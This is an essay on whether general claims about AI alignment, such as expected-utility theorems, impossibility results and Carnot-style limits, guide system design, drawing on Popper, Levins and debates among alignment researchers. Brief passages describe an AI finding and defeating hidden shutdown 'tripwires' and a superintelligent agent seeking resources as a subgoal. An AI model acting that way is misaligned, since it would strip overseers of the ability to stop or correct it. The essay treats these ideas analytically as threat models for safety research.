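# How general claims about AI alignment trade off against guidance for design

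## The argument and the replies to it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what the people responsible for them want. Most of these systems learn their behaviour from data or feedback instead of having it written by hand. An engineer chooses an architecture, the structure within which the system learns, and then trains the system by adjusting its many internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve by some measure. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the system's action for every situation it can meet. Much of the difficulty of alignment arises because the engineer chooses the architecture, the data and the measure but does not choose the policy directly.

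Language models are the familiar example. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes how a model is trained to predict the next word in a sequence. It can't predict the word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to each candidate because the number of possible words is finite. Later, people rate its answers, and training adjusts the parameters so that good answers score higher and bad ones lower. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, which passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers.

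Some claims about alignment cover every learning system, and others cover only a few. One general claim is that an objective goes wrong when it leaves out something people care about. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, illustrates this with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's only objective is a full cauldron, and a dry floor counts for nothing, so it floods the workshop. The claim doesn't depend on what the broom is made of or how it got its objective.

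One architecture-specific claim is that a long enough calculation in a transformer has to pass through text that the model writes, where a person might read it. This is because the transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of calculation it can do in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. A recurrent network carries a hidden state forward from step to step and can continue a calculation there without writing it down, so an engineer can use the claim to monitor a transformer but not a recurrent network.

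### The argument in steps

The argument against relying on general claims goes like this:

1. A claim that is true of every possible learning system excludes none of them.
2. Guidance for design consists in excluding options. An engineer who has learned something useful has fewer designs left to consider.
3. So a claim that is true of every possible learning system gives no guidance by itself.
4. So any guidance must come from further premises.

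People who make the argument usually want the stronger conclusion that the further premises must be about a particular architecture or training method. That doesn't follow from the four steps. In the cauldron case, the further premise is that Mickey wants a dry floor, which is a fact about Mickey. Other premises might be about the environment or how well the system performs. The stronger conclusion is the one that matters for deciding what research to do, and it needs support from examples.

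One reply is that general claims rule out whole classes of designs. A designer starts from a specification, a list of properties that a system should have together, and a claim about all systems can show that no system could have them all. It can also show that a type of safeguard won't last. In a MIRI research agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) reject as unsatisfactory in the long term any solution that must "critically depend on the system's ignorance of a certain discoverable fact". This rules out some real proposals, such as the "tripwires" suggested in 2011 by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI. These were hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it misbehaved, and a hidden tripwire works only until the system finds it. The objection applies whatever the system's architecture, as long as the system is good enough at finding things out.

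The other reply is that general claims help researchers decide what to measure or where to search, even if they don't exclude any designs. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out a programme of this kind in "Selection Theorems" (2021). Training, evolution and markets all select for systems that do well, and he wanted theorems about which internal structures this selection tends to produce. Such a theorem would give a researcher a reason to look for the structure inside a trained network, even if it leaves open which layer to examine. A defender of the argument can accept all of this and answer that it guides research but not yet design. That answer seems fair, but it makes the argument's conclusion much less interesting.

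### The case for starting from a design

An early version of the argument came from outside the field. People kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky helped run, to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which was working on a theory of "Friendliness" meant to make a future superhuman machine safe. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, an edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed whether anyone could usefully do such work yet. Karnofsky said it "seems a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn accepted the comparison but said it didn't change his mind. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, for whom even badly timed research is better than none.

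Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was on the same call and made the point more strongly. His leading guess was that the Institute's concepts "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the bomb might not exist, or might look so different from what people expected that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. On this view, a theory that fits the wrong kind of machine could do damage as well as waste effort.

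A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the probability above 90% that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He also offered design guidance based on the software of the day. A program like Google Maps calculates which route scores best and displays it, whereas an agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. He thought programmers could build a much safer "tool" by keeping the calculation and leaving out the action. This advice is concrete, and it depends on an architecture in which the code for calculating can be separated from the code for acting.

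Karnofsky told Tallinn that the Institute's work would matter only if a dangerous machine took the form of a computer rewriting its own source code. He also noticed that its theory was useful only to programmers who could deliberately write a utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents what an agent prefers) into the machine. Learning systems in general don't meet either condition. So some of the work that looked too general in fact depended on one kind of machine, and most companies went on to build a different kind.

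Karnofsky's own prediction did no better. In the emails that followed the 2011 call, he argued that most useful superhuman programs came from people who had worked out the algorithm themselves, and he found it hard to imagine general intelligence coming from trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. Later language models learned from text, and nobody wrote their algorithms for answering questions. The separation of tool from agent proved hard to maintain for a more ordinary reason. A systems administrator commented under the 2012 essay that once a program answers a question reliably, he gives it the power to act, because that saves him work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, answered the essay's distinction between tools and agents in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. In 2016, Karnofsky announced that he had changed his mind about how much the risks from AI matter.

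Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at UC Berkeley, made a more careful case in November 2016. He asked researchers to concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning human-level AI built with known methods and without any new insight into how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of this was better than 10%. But researchers could already describe roughly what such a system would look like, and they still had no workable method for aligning it.

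Part of his case is a calculation of how much not knowing the architecture slows alignment work. He assumes the worst case, in which the work is useless unless it fits the architecture that people end up building. If the most likely candidate has probability *p*, a researcher who works on it does useful work with probability *p*, while one who knew the answer in advance would always do useful work. Knowing the architecture therefore speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* is a quarter, the speedup is at most fourfold, so not knowing is a real disadvantage but hardly a reason to stop work until the architecture is known.

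Christiano also thought the worst case was unrealistic, because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details of architecture. He expected such systems to learn by reinforcement from a reward signal that is easy to calculate, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a signal. This premise about training doesn't cover every learning system, but it covers far more than transformers, and a good deal of alignment research is about as general.

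Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the argument has to cover every way someone might solve it. This is a difficulty for general theory, since impossibility proofs are the general claims that would rule out the most. He didn't think such proofs were out of reach, though. One of his reasons for optimism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* is that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible.

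The two camps were closer in practice than this makes them sound. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. One is avoiding side effects, the problem in the flooded workshop example. MIRI started its own machine learning project the same year, and its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explicitly states the premise that future general AI may plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning systems.

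### Jet engines and rockets

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put the argument bluntly. NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* reports that he told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post that collects his remarks, quotes him as saying that until there is a "semi credible design, we are discussing the sex of angels".

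LeCun explained the comparison in an interview with TIME, titled *Yann LeCun*. He said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet might blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. On this view, general claims about how AI might fail are easy to make, and the valuable knowledge comes from designing the system. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during those decades.

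That note points to a premise unrelated to generality, about whether people can recover from AI failures. LeCun expects the process to hurt some people but not wipe out humanity, so engineers can learn from each failure. Tallinn's view in 2011 was that nobody could correct or reverse a sudden takeoff in AI capability. Someone who agrees with LeCun here can wait for a design even if general theory is quite informative, while someone who agrees with Tallinn has a reason to want general theory even if it tells us little.

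The history of engines also supports general claims more than LeCun's use of it suggests. He lists thermodynamics among the things one would need to explain how turbojets became safe, and thermodynamics is about as general as engineering knowledge gets. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out a limit that applies to every heat engine, whatever its mechanism. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T*ₕ and gives off waste heat at *T*꜀ can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of that heat into work. An engineer in 1930 who had never seen a turbojet could have used this limit to reject an impossible proposal and to see that running hotter raises the maximum efficiency. But she couldn't have learned from it how to stop a turbine blade from cracking, so LeCun's argument is stronger on safety in particular.

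Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) to defend, by analogy with rockets, MIRI's "agent foundations" research into what good reasoning and decision-making amount to in idealised agents. It is set in a world that has rockets but lacks Newton's mechanics, where a researcher studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her critic thinks this is silly work for a rocket scientist, since real rockets face wind and weather. She answers, roughly, that people who can't solve the easy version, without air, shouldn't be confident about reaching the Moon.

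The cannonball is a good test of the argument because the answer is known. Close to the surface of an airless Earth, a circular orbit requires a speed of √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres per second, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the Earth's radius. This holds for a cannonball of any mass or material. A general law and facts about the planet therefore let a designer rule out every gun that fires too slowly, without assuming anything about how the gun is built. But Newton's mechanics had been passing tests for more than two centuries before anyone flew to the Moon. Yudkowsky's story shows how much such a theory would be worth, but gives little reason to think that agent foundations will produce one.

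Wentworth tried to give a reason in "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation" (2022). Designers work with approximate stand-ins for what they want, and strong optimisation tends to find the cases where the two differ. He concluded that alignment needs concepts exact enough to hold up under strong optimisation, and that research on idealised agents is a way to find them. The argument gives more support for searching for such concepts than for expecting the search to succeed.

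MIRI's recent public case has a narrower premise than its older theory did. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, limit their central claim to superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding. This premise restricts how the superintelligence is built, though it still covers a broad range of methods.

LeCun now has a design to promote. He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, which he hopes will bring "a complete change of the blueprints of intelligent systems" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026). The systems he has in mind contain a world model, which predicts the state of the world that would follow a given action. They use it to search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome matches a target.

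This gives LeCun some architecture-specific safety advice that an engineer could use. He told TIME that because the output comes from a search, designers can hard-wire further objectives as guardrails, and the system will be unable to produce an output that violates them. He explained to Manyika that a pure language model produces its answer piece by piece and does no search, so on his account it can't have this safeguard. But the lesson of the cauldron applies to the new design too, since a search that respects every guardrail still takes no account of whatever the guardrails leave out. LeCun thinks choosing the guardrails is somewhat like writing laws for people, and easier than others have made it sound.

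LeCun's confidence has not dropped. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported his view on 1 October. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. While still at Meta, he had called the generative AI of the time "not very controllable" in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*.

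LeCun said at Sciences Po in September that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) observes that he therefore disagrees with Amodei, who wants to slow the race to build the most capable models, about the technology as well as the risk. If LeCun is right, safety results about transformers will lose much of their value when designs change, and the claims that survive will be those that never depended on transformers. If he is wrong, a credible design already exists and people can work on making it safe. There is a case for waiting only if he is right, and it is a good case only if engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes.

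### Seven cases

Examining actual claims about AI is a better way to judge how much an engineer can learn from general ones than comparing AI with other machines, which doesn't settle the question. Each claim can be judged by its design content, meaning how far it narrows the choices open to someone building a system. Seven claims make a reasonable test, because alignment researchers have drawn practical conclusions from all of them and we can work out what each one assumes about a system and what it excludes.

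The cases run roughly from the widest scope to the narrowest. Expected-utility theorems come first, because critics charge that they are compatible with any behaviour. Next are the no-free-lunch theorems, which LeCun himself cites against the idea of a completely general intelligence, and then claims about what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. Theorems about whether an agent will let people shut it down don't depend on architecture either, but they concern properties that designers want. A theorem about world models adds a premise about competence. Work on belief states examines the internals of networks that have learned to predict sequences, and the last case, written reasoning, depends on how transformers pass text through their layers.

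The order is only approximate, because a claim can be broad about architecture and narrow about goals or environments, but it still allows a test. If usable guidance has to come from architecture-specific premises, it should be nearly absent from the early cases and appear only in the last two. A shutdown theorem that shows designers which property to give up would be evidence against this, as would a result about transformers that doesn't narrow designers' options.

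## When a wider claim says less

The four-step argument starts from the fact that widening a class can shorten the list of properties all its members share but can't lengthen it. If every learning system has some property, then every transformer has it too, because transformers are learning systems. But transformers have a fixed number of layers, and learning systems in general don't.

Widening a claim to cover more cases doesn't always shorten the list of properties they all share. If the added cases have every property on the list, the list stays the same and no guidance is lost. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens.

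### Eight designs

Suppose an engineer must decide whether a system will carry a hidden state from one step to the next, whether it will keep learning after release, and whether it will search through possible actions before it acts. These three yes/no decisions give her 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible designs.

A claim that is true of all eight designs doesn't help her choose between them. "The system's behaviour depends on its training data" is one such claim, though it is perhaps important. If she accepts that a safe system must neither carry a hidden state nor keep learning after release, she can rule out six designs, leaving one that searches and one that doesn't.

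If a claim leaves the designer with *n* of her *N* designs, its design content is log₂(*N*/*n*) bits, so each bit halves the list. The claim about training data leaves all eight designs and has log₂(8/8) = 0 bits, while the one that leaves two has log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

| What the engineer learns | Designs left | Design content |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour depends on training data | 8 | 0 bits |
| A safe system can't combine a hidden state with learning after release | 6 | about 0.4 bits |
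| A safe system has no hidden state | 4 | 1 bit |
| A safe system has no hidden state and doesn't learn after release | 2 | 2 bits |

A claim's design content depends on how she draws up the list. Suppose she replaces the yes/no choice about hidden state with four sizes (none, small, medium and large). The list grows to 16 designs, and the last claim in the table still leaves the same two, so its design content rises to 3 bits, although nobody has discovered anything new about safety. Claims can therefore be compared in bits only when they are measured against the same list.

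The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general version of this point in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), where he held that the content of a scientific statement lies in what it forbids. One statement has more content than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and more. Many pairs of statements can't be compared this way, and he thought that any single numerical scale for ranking them all must be partly arbitrary. But when two statements can be compared this way, the result doesn't depend on how anyone counts what they forbid. The last claim in the table therefore has more design content than the one above it on any list that includes these features.

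On this account, a tautology has no content because it rules out nothing. A contradiction rules out everything, which would make it the most informative statement, so Popper also required a theory to be consistent. Similarly, a claim that rules out all eight designs helps the engineer only if it is true, in which case she needs to consider more designs.

### What an impossibility result excludes

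The claim about training data is unconditional because it attributes a property to every learning system. Many general claims in alignment are conditional, with the form "any system with property A also has property B". For example, any system that keeps learning after release can drift away from the behaviour its testers checked. This claim is true of all eight designs. Four of them keep learning and can drift, and the other four don't meet the condition, so they can't be counterexamples.

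By itself, the conditional claim has zero bits of design content. But if the engineer wants her test results to stay valid after release, she can use the claim to rule out the four designs that keep learning, which gives her one bit. She couldn't have identified those designs from her wish alone. As in the cauldron case, the added premise is about what someone wants, not about architecture.

An impossibility result is a proof that no system can have all of a stated set of properties. One example comes from data compression, where a program is lossless if it can restore the original file exactly. No lossless program, in any programming language, can make every file shorter. There are 2ⁿ different files that are *n* bits long, but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files. A program that shortened every *n*-bit file would have to turn at least two of them into the same shorter file, and it could not restore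 both.

The proof that no lossless compressor can shorten every file rules out a specification, but it doesn't rule out any program that someone could write. An engineer whose customer asks for such a compressor can refuse without looking at any code. The engineer can then ask whether the customer would rather give up lossless compression or shortening every file, since the proof doesn't determine which one to give up.

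This shows a mistake in the argument. Its second step treats guidance as ruling out options, and its third assumes, without saying so, that the options are systems that could exist. An impossibility proof would teach nothing to someone with a complete list of buildable systems, but engineers don't have such a list. They start from what they want without knowing whether it is possible, so a claim that is true of every possible system can rule out some of the things they are trying to build.

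The other forms of general claim exclude specifications too. "Any system with A also has B" is equivalent to "no system has A and lacks B", and "every system has B" is equivalent to "no system lacks B". A general claim is useful when it excludes something someone wanted. Nobody was trying to build a learning system whose behaviour has nothing to do with its training data, so ruling that out doesn't help anyone.

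Counting bits can mislead about how useful a result is to a designer. With three desirable properties, there are eight possible specifications, since a designer can require any combination of them, including none. If any two are achievable together, a proof that no system has all three rules out one specification out of eight, which is only log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. But the specification requiring all three properties may be the only one the designer had considered. She must then find a design that meets a weaker specification, and the proof doesn't help with that.

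### Popper's orbits

Popper's view of universality looks like the opposite of the argument's. He compared four conceivable laws:

- *p*: all heavenly bodies that move in closed orbits move in circles.
- *q*: all planets move in circles.
- *r*: all heavenly bodies that move in closed orbits move in ellipses.
- *s*: all planets move in ellipses.

The first law entails the other three, because planets are heavenly bodies and a circle is a kind of ellipse. The last follows from each of the others. *q* has a narrower subject than *p*, so it rules out less. For example, a moon with an elongated orbit would refute *p* but not *q*. So if the predicate stays the same, the more universal law has more content. Popper concluded that scientists should look for the most universal and most precise laws they can find, since both qualities make a law easier to refute.

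The conflict disappears if we consider only true laws. The law that forbids the most here, *p*, is false. Widening a true law often means loosening its predicate to keep it true, and this loosening reduces the law's content. Astronomers describe the shape of a closed orbit by its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long, thin ellipse. None of the eight planets has an eccentricity above about 0.21, but Halley's comet has one of about 0.97. A law that covers both has to permit almost any ellipse. If comets moved like planets, astronomers could have extended the limit of 0.21 to them without losing any content.

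Widening a claim adds content and loosening it removes content, and we can't tell by logic alone which effect is larger. By Popper's standard, *q* and *r* aren't even comparable, since *q* is more precise and *r* is more universal. The argument against general claims depends on the assumption that loosening always removes more content than widening adds.

An engineer who has settled on a transformer learns no more from a law about all learning systems than from the same law restricted to transformers, because both rule out the same transformers. The wider law's extra content is about systems she isn't building. That content is useful to someone who hasn't chosen an architecture yet, or who expects it to change before the work is finished. A result that covers every candidate architecture removes the gamble in Christiano's calculation, as long as it is still precise enough to use.

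### Levins and his critics

Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether scientists must give up one virtue of a model to get another. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) argued that the obvious way to model a group of interacting species, by including everything, wouldn't work. He thought it might take 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Computers couldn't solve the equations, he wrote, and even if they could, nobody would understand the solution.

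Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision in the same model. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and made precise forecasts for particular situations. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, using exact equations for predators and prey that left out things like time lags. Levins gave up precision. When comparing tropical and temperate species, for instance, his models predicted that one quantity would be larger than another, but not by how much.

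One of Levins's own results shows what a general claim can leave out. He argued that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live in a wide range of conditions. The result depends only on the uncertainty, so it holds whether the environment is uncertain because it changes over time, is patchy or produces little food. But a biologist who knows only that a habitat is uncertain can't tell why, and needs further models to apply the result to that habitat. Levins concluded that general models are "necessary but not sufficient for understanding nature". The argument about alignment is similar, except that Levins wanted specific models to supplement the general ones, whereas critics of alignment theory tend to want specific models to replace them.

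Levins also tested whether a result was general by trying to derive it from several models that simplify in different ways. He reached the claim about niches through three models, only one of which represented genes explicitly. A standard growth equation implied that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller average populations, but adding a term for outside predation could reverse that result. Alignment researchers can similarly check whether a result still holds when they change the architecture.

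Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that there was any necessary tradeoff. They called a model more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect, and precise if it yields point predictions. They then compared two equations for how fast a population of size *N* grows:

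d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + *αN*²

In the first equation, growth is proportional to population size. The second adds an effect of crowding and reduces to the first when *α* is zero, so it is both more general and more realistic. Once someone fills in the numbers, it gives point predictions, just as the first does.

This example is closer to the alignment argument than it looks. The second equation covers more populations because it leaves *α* open. If *r* is positive, the population levels off at −*r*/*α* when *α* is negative, grows exponentially when *α* is zero, and grows faster still when *α* is positive. An ecologist who doesn't know *α* can't predict which will happen. Measuring it gives her a forecast, but only for populations with that value. Orzack and Sober noticed that filling in the numbers makes a model less general and considered this trivial, but it is the main point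 for someone who has to build something.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins said he had never claimed that the three virtues couldn't increase together, since anyone can improve a bad model in every respect at once. He claimed that nobody can maximise all three, because a modeller eventually reaches a boundary where more of one means less of another. If adding terms always improved everything, he asked, "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?"

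He also distinguished generality in mathematics, where a generalisation covers every member of a class, from generality in science, where a biologist's generalisation may cover only most tropical forests or most beetles. There is therefore room between "every learning system" and "every transformer" for claims that have a few exceptions but can still be both wide and informative. However, an engineer can't be sure her own system isn't an exception, which is a serious drawback in safety work because the exceptions may be exactly what she is worried about.

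More detail isn't always an improvement, either. In Levins's example, the statement that plants need nutrients is general and realistic. A model that includes only zinc and magnesium is more specific but less realistic, because it leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium with no indication that they are missing. Architecture-specific safety arguments can go wrong in the same way if they include a few details of a design but omit the ones that matter.

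Odenbaugh (2002) defended Levins's thesis in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*. He argued that it is about how people with severe limitations build models of complex systems, and not just about the models' formal properties. If so, better instruments and computers could ease the tradeoff, which they couldn't do if it were a matter of logic.

### Electrons and cane toads

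Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, worked out which part is a matter of logic. They defined three relations that can hold between two virtues of a model:

- In a strict tradeoff, raising one virtue always lowers the other.
- In an increase tradeoff, nobody can raise both at once, though one may rise while the other stays put.
- In a Levins tradeoff, nobody can maximise both at once, though both may rise for a while.

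They also separated two meanings of generality. One is the number of actual targets that a model fits, and the other is the number of possible targets it fits, whether or not they exist. They defined precision as how finely a modeller specifies the model's parameters.

Precision trades off strictly against the number of possible targets. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. A modeller's description gives a range for each parameter, and it picks out every model whose values fall within the ranges. For instance, it might put the growth rate of a population between 1% and 3% a year.
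2. Making the description more precise means narrowing a range, say to between 2% and 3%. The new description picks out only some of the models that the old one did.
3. A population that grows at 1.5% fitted the old description and doesn't fit the new one. It may not exist, but it is possible, and that is enough.
4. So narrowing a range always loses some possible targets, and widening it always gains some.

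Either description may allow infinitely many populations, so "fewer" has to mean that the new set is a proper subset of the old one. Popper used this relation to compare what two statements forbid. The proof covers only changes to how tightly a modeller specifies the same parameters, so it doesn't rule out replacing a bad description with one that is both tighter and more widely true.

Making a model more precise can't increase the number of actual targets it fits, and how much it reduces that number depends on how alike the targets are. Matthewson and Weisberg contrasted electrons with cane toads. Every electron has the same mass, about 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, so a physicist can specify it to as many decimal places as she can measure and her model will still fit every electron. Cane toads differ in size, so a biologist's model that specifies their length to the nearest millimetre will fit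 hardly any of them.

The same thing can happen with the eight designs. Suppose engineers only ever build the two that have no hidden state and don't learn after release. A researcher who covers all eight can't assume anything about hidden states, but if she covers only those two, she can assume there are none, and her claims will still apply to everything engineers build.

How alike things are also depends on which property we compare. Electrons all have the same mass and charge but move at different speeds. Similarly, a claim about all learning systems might be precise about one property and very vague about another, so it makes little sense to ask whether general claims are informative without specifying the property they describe.

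### What anyone can measure

Even if systems are alike, an engineer has to be able to check that a claim applies to her own system. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, Rice (2025) argued that models which scientists can easily compare with experiments tend to be hard to apply elsewhere, and vice versa. He thought that achieving one aim usually makes the other harder, to a degree that depends on the case, but he didn't consider this a strict tradeoff.

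He gave an example for each side. Kenneth Wilson ran eight experiments on a beetle that lays its eggs on seeds, to test models of how many eggs a female should lay at a time. Larvae on the same seed compete for food, so each additional egg is worth less. Wilson could compare his models directly with measurements, but the resulting numbers are hard to apply to other insects. R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem about natural selection, by contrast, is meant to apply to any evolving population. It uses the rate at which a trait spreads or declines, and Fisher admitted that the data needed to calculate the genetic changes in a real population "will always be lacking".

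Some quantities in alignment theory are hard to measure directly, which makes them more like Fisher's than Wilson's. For example, nobody can read a utility function off a trained network, so a theorem about utility functions may apply very widely and still be hard to use.

In Rice's last example, both aims can be met together. Physicists who study materials often work with properties at an intermediate scale, much larger than single particles but smaller than the whole object. These properties are stable enough to measure with X-rays or neutrons. They also depend very little on the smallest-scale details, so the same model works for many materials. An alignment researcher would want a similar property, one that she can measure in today's networks and that doesn't depend much on their architecture. Rice's example shows that such properties exist in physics, but that isn't evidence that they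 exist in neural networks.

Rice also pointed out that scientists often apply models to systems that violate the models' assumptions, as they do with the ideal gas law. This works well for approximate calculations but is riskier with impossibility results, because the proof rules nothing out for a system that violates its assumptions.

### How alike are learning systems?

The argument's first premise covers every possible learning system, so Matthewson and Weisberg's proof applies in full. These systems include ones nobody would want, such as a program that always learns the opposite of what its data suggest. Any claim true of both that program and a useful one has to be quite weak. But engineers only need claims about the systems people will actually build, and how detailed those claims can be depends on how alike those systems are.

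Companies train their models on similar text, with similar objectives, and throw away the ones that perform badly, which gives us reason to expect the models to be much alike. The models they keep are a tiny and unusual part of what is possible. A competence premise, an assumption about how well a system performs, may therefore support many of the conclusions that people expect to draw from premises about architecture. Researchers can also check directly whether networks with different architectures learn similar things.

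Today's learning systems may be alike only because the industry settled on the transformer. Electrons all have the same mass as a matter of physics, but learning systems may not stay alike if designs change as LeCun expects. Researchers can measure how alike today's systems are, but not whether they will stay that way.

Impossibility results are less prone to this problem. The compression proof would hold even if every compression program worked in a completely different way. A similar proof about AI could help designers even if learning systems had little else in common, provided that its assumptions held for all of them and it ruled out something designers wanted.

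## Expected-utility theorems and behaviour of every kind

The compression proof is useful because it rules out a compressor that a customer might ask for. Critics think the expected-utility theorem most often quoted about AI agents rules out no designs, because every system anyone could build already satisfies it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Receiving an apple for certain is also a lottery, with one outcome of probability 1.

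### Four axioms and three cents

The theorem is about agents whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other percentage.

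An agent obeys all four exactly when there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

Suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries. We can set the utility of an apple at 1 and of a cherry at 0. By continuity, there is some chance *p* at which the agent is indifferent between a certain banana and a lottery that gives an apple with chance *p* and a cherry otherwise. If *p* is 0.7, a banana has utility 0.7. We can predict that the agent will take a banana over a coin flip between an apple and a cherry, because 0.7 is more than the coin flip's expected utility of 0.5.

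Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at UC Berkeley, described the theorem as a compact way to write down choices. A full record of an agent's choices between ten outcomes has 45 entries, one for each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but ten utilities still cover every choice between them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those utilities are.

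People often break the axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a case in which many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If *u*(*x*) is the utility of *x* million dollars, the first preference requires 0.11*u*(1) to be greater than 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second requires it to be less.

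The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose things for no gain. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It starts with an apple. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the trades. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

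The three cents matter only if the agent wants money for something, so AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) supposes that the agent likes any fruit better than none and can buy fruit with money. There are similar arguments for the other axioms, though the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the argument for completeness in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

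The theorem does exclude some behaviour in the fruit example. An agent that is never indifferent can answer the three questions (apple or banana, banana or cherry, cherry or apple) in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles. Transitivity rules out only the cycles, which gives about 0.4 bits of information about the agent's answers.

### From coherence to goals

Alignment researchers call an agent "coherent" if it obeys axioms like these, and they use "coherence arguments" to mean arguments such as the money pump. One might expect a very capable agent to be coherent, because if people could spot a way to pump it, the agent could too, and would have a reason to fix the problem.

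Some people went on to conclude that a very capable agent would pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah said he used to hear this often. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), he set out the reasoning he rejects roughly like this:

1. Someone will build superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
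3. We can therefore model it as maximising expected utility.
4. It will therefore pursue subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources, and will kill us all.

If the reasoning worked, it would also give designers a great deal of guidance. Shah understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent AI except its utility function. If so, designers could rule out every alignment proposal except those that change the utility function, without knowing anything about the AI's architecture.

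Wei Dai, an independent researcher, thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky, who had limited his claim to strongly optimised agents and had described ways to build a powerful AI without strong optimisation. Yudkowsky estimated a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to matter for human survival would be strongly optimised. That estimate is a forecast about how people will build AI, and it can't be derived from a theorem about preferences.

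### A robot that only twitches

Shah's objection, which he published in 2018, is to the last step. He took an arbitrary policy and wrote down a utility function that it maximises. Let *h* be a history, meaning everything that the agent has observed and done so far, and let *a* be an action. Then:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better.

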